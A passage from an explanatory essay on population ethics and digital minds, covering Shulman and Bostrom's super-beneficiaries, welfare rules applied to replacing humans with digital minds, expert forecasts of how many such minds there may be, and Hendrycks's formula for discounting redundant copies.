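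The calculation also has a problem that doesn't depend on future people. If a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years, average life expectancy would be 42 years, which is more than 40, so the basic model would recommend launching. Someone might accept a gamble in which everyone faced the same odds and still reject a plan that was certain to kill nearly everyone to benefit a few.

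### Minds that could be copied

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider beings that could get far more welfare from the same resources than humans can. They call such a being a super-beneficiary. They assume that suitably designed software could be conscious, and they describe several ways in which it might use resources more efficiently:

- Copying: anyone with enough computers could duplicate an adult mind almost immediately, whereas raising a human adult takes decades.
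- Cost of living: if the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.
- Speed: a mind running a thousand times faster than ours could experience a thousand years of life in one calendar year, although it would need more hardware.
- Pleasure: a few seconds in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters as much, so evolution may have made our pains stronger than our pleasures. A designer would not have to.

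If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a designer could also create a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. This is the most doubtful route, because some theories of welfare exclude preferences that seem unreasonable. But Shulman and Bostrom's argument holds if any one route works, and cheap copying alone could make the total welfare of digital minds enormous. The same efficiency could produce enormous suffering, which both the total view and the procreation asymmetry give us strong reasons to prevent.

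Shulman and Bostrom point out that person-affecting views can deny that we have reason to create happy digital minds, but these views give humans less protection once the minds exist. If a government pays everyone a basic income, and digital minds multiply quickly and have an equal claim to it, an equal payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. Giving the money to whoever would benefit most could mean paying for a year of a digital mind's life instead of a day of a human's. If every digital mind could vote, they could also outvote humans on who owns what.

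### Replacing humans with happier beings

Suppose the resources that support one human at welfare level 8 could instead support ten digital minds at level 800. Starting with 100 humans, we replace them one at a time until only digital minds remain. The table uses the same multiplier and rank weights as before, with a β of 0.9.

| Rule | 100 humans | After one replacement | After all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
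| Sum | 800 | 8,792 | 800,000 |
| Average | 8 | 80.7 | 800 |
| Critical level of 5 | 300 | 8,247 | 795,000 |
| Variable-value | 80.0 | 807 | 8,000 |
| Rank-discounted | 80.0 | 80.2 | 8,000 |

Under all five rules, every replacement is an improvement. Choosing the average view over the total view therefore doesn't protect humanity here, because the newcomers are both more numerous and happier. Extra concern for the worse off doesn't protect humanity either, because each replacement removes a human life with low welfare. A critical level prevents the replacements from counting as improvements only if it is at least 888, and at that level every human life makes the outcome worse.

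A strict person-affecting view rejects replacing people who already exist, because they lose and nobody gains. It gives no reason to prefer either option when the choice is between creating future humans and creating future digital minds. Meacham's version favours the digital minds. It would pair each human at welfare level 8 with a digital mind at 800, so creating the humans would leave each human 792 units short.

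Under some rules, variety matters. The Saturation View favours keeping some humans if the digital minds are similar to one another and numerous enough. Another option is to apply diminishing returns to whole groups, for example by taking the square root of each group's total welfare. If digital minds get 1,000 times as much welfare from a unit of resources, the best share of resources for humans is then about 0.1%. With a logarithm instead of a square root, the best share is half. However, someone has to decide what counts as a group. Splitting a group with a total of 1,000 into two groups with 500 each raises the sum of the square roots from 31.6 to 44.7, although nobody is better off.

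Even if a world of digital minds would be better, we might have no duty to bring it about. Shulman and Bostrom note that many non-utilitarian theories allow people to keep their own possessions and forbid taking other people's. They propose a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. On the total view, this would be about 99.99% as good as the best possible outcome. It might also be at least 90% as good for humans as getting everything, because advanced technology would make even a tiny share enormous.

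The compromise is harder to accept than the percentages suggest. If all the resources could support 10¹⁵ happy digital minds, 0.01% could support 100 billion of them, so a committed defender of the total view would still see a huge loss. The compromise is more attractive to someone who is unsure which rule is right or has to reach agreement with people who hold different ones. It would also have to last after digital minds became the majority. Shulman and Bostrom consider designing minds that want to keep the agreement, but ask whether it would be wrong to shape their preferences to guarantee their consent.

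### How many digital minds there may be

Nobody has settled whether any present AI system has welfare. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts about computer systems that have subjective experience and at least roughly as much capacity for welfare as a typical human. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, and a 4.5% chance that someone will have created one by 2025, rising to 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

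The experts then assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median forecast was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. Most doubted that beings with more than 1,000 times human capacity would contribute much within a decade, so on these forecasts making many copies matters more at first than making extraordinarily happy minds. The experts disagreed about whether digital minds would have good lives overall, but leaned slightly towards yes. That question matters most on the total view, because it determines whether a billion such lives would be an enormous gain or loss.

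Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The forecasts show what people who have thought about the subject expect, but are weak evidence about whether software can feel anything.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) counts AI systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality, the ability to learn and general intelligence, which avoids the question of whether they are conscious. It estimates demand from the ways people might use such systems, and supply from trends in computer chips. The estimates suggest there could be hundreds of millions of these systems by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, although the plausible range covers several orders of magnitude. In a typical scenario, most are virtual friends, assistants and game characters.

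These figures can't simply be added to the human population. A system with all the traits might have no welfare, and Shiller thinks current systems deserve moral consideration only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems meet the theories' requirements in some non-obvious way. It is also unclear what counts as one mind. A single model running on one group of chips might provide a hundred people with virtual friends. Shiller counts these friends as a hundred individuals, because he defines individuals by their roles. If each has a welfare level of 3, the total is 300, but if there is only one mind at 3, the total is 3. On the average view, the weight the system should get depends on the same count.

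### Discounting redundant lives

Hendrycks's formula weights wellbeing by connection to an agent's own pattern of information. He also offers a version that doesn't reward copying, in which the connection from each piece of information is divided among everyone who carries it. A thousand identical copies of a mind then have the same combined connection as one copy.

A community can apply the formula to its own shared pattern, which includes its history, laws and culture. Suppose 1,000 people at welfare level 8 carry the whole pattern, giving a value of 8, and 30% of it is generic information that any newcomer would also carry. If 9,000 strangers at welfare level 1 arrive, they take over 90% of the credit for the generic part. The value changes by

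0.9 × 0.3 × (1 − 8) = −1.89

and falls to 6.11. A larger number of strangers could never make up for their low welfare, so the formula blocks the Repugnant Conclusion from this community's point of view.

Discounting redundancy doesn't always prevent the replacement of humanity, although Hendrycks also claims that it does. If digital minds with welfare of 800 replaced all 1,000 humans and carried only the generic 30%, the community's distinctive culture would be gone, yet the value would be 0.3 × 800 = 240 instead of 8. Replacement would be an improvement whenever the digital minds' welfare exceeded about 27. A smaller overlap or Hendrycks's optional extra weight for the worse off would raise this threshold, but neither would rule out replacement by minds that are happy enough.

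Hendrycks rejects the idea that we should compare populations from no particular point of view, so the formula is not meant to be impartial. A community of digital minds could use the same formula to give humans very little weight. The discount also applies to suffering, so a thousand identical copies in agony would together have the same weight as a single sufferer.
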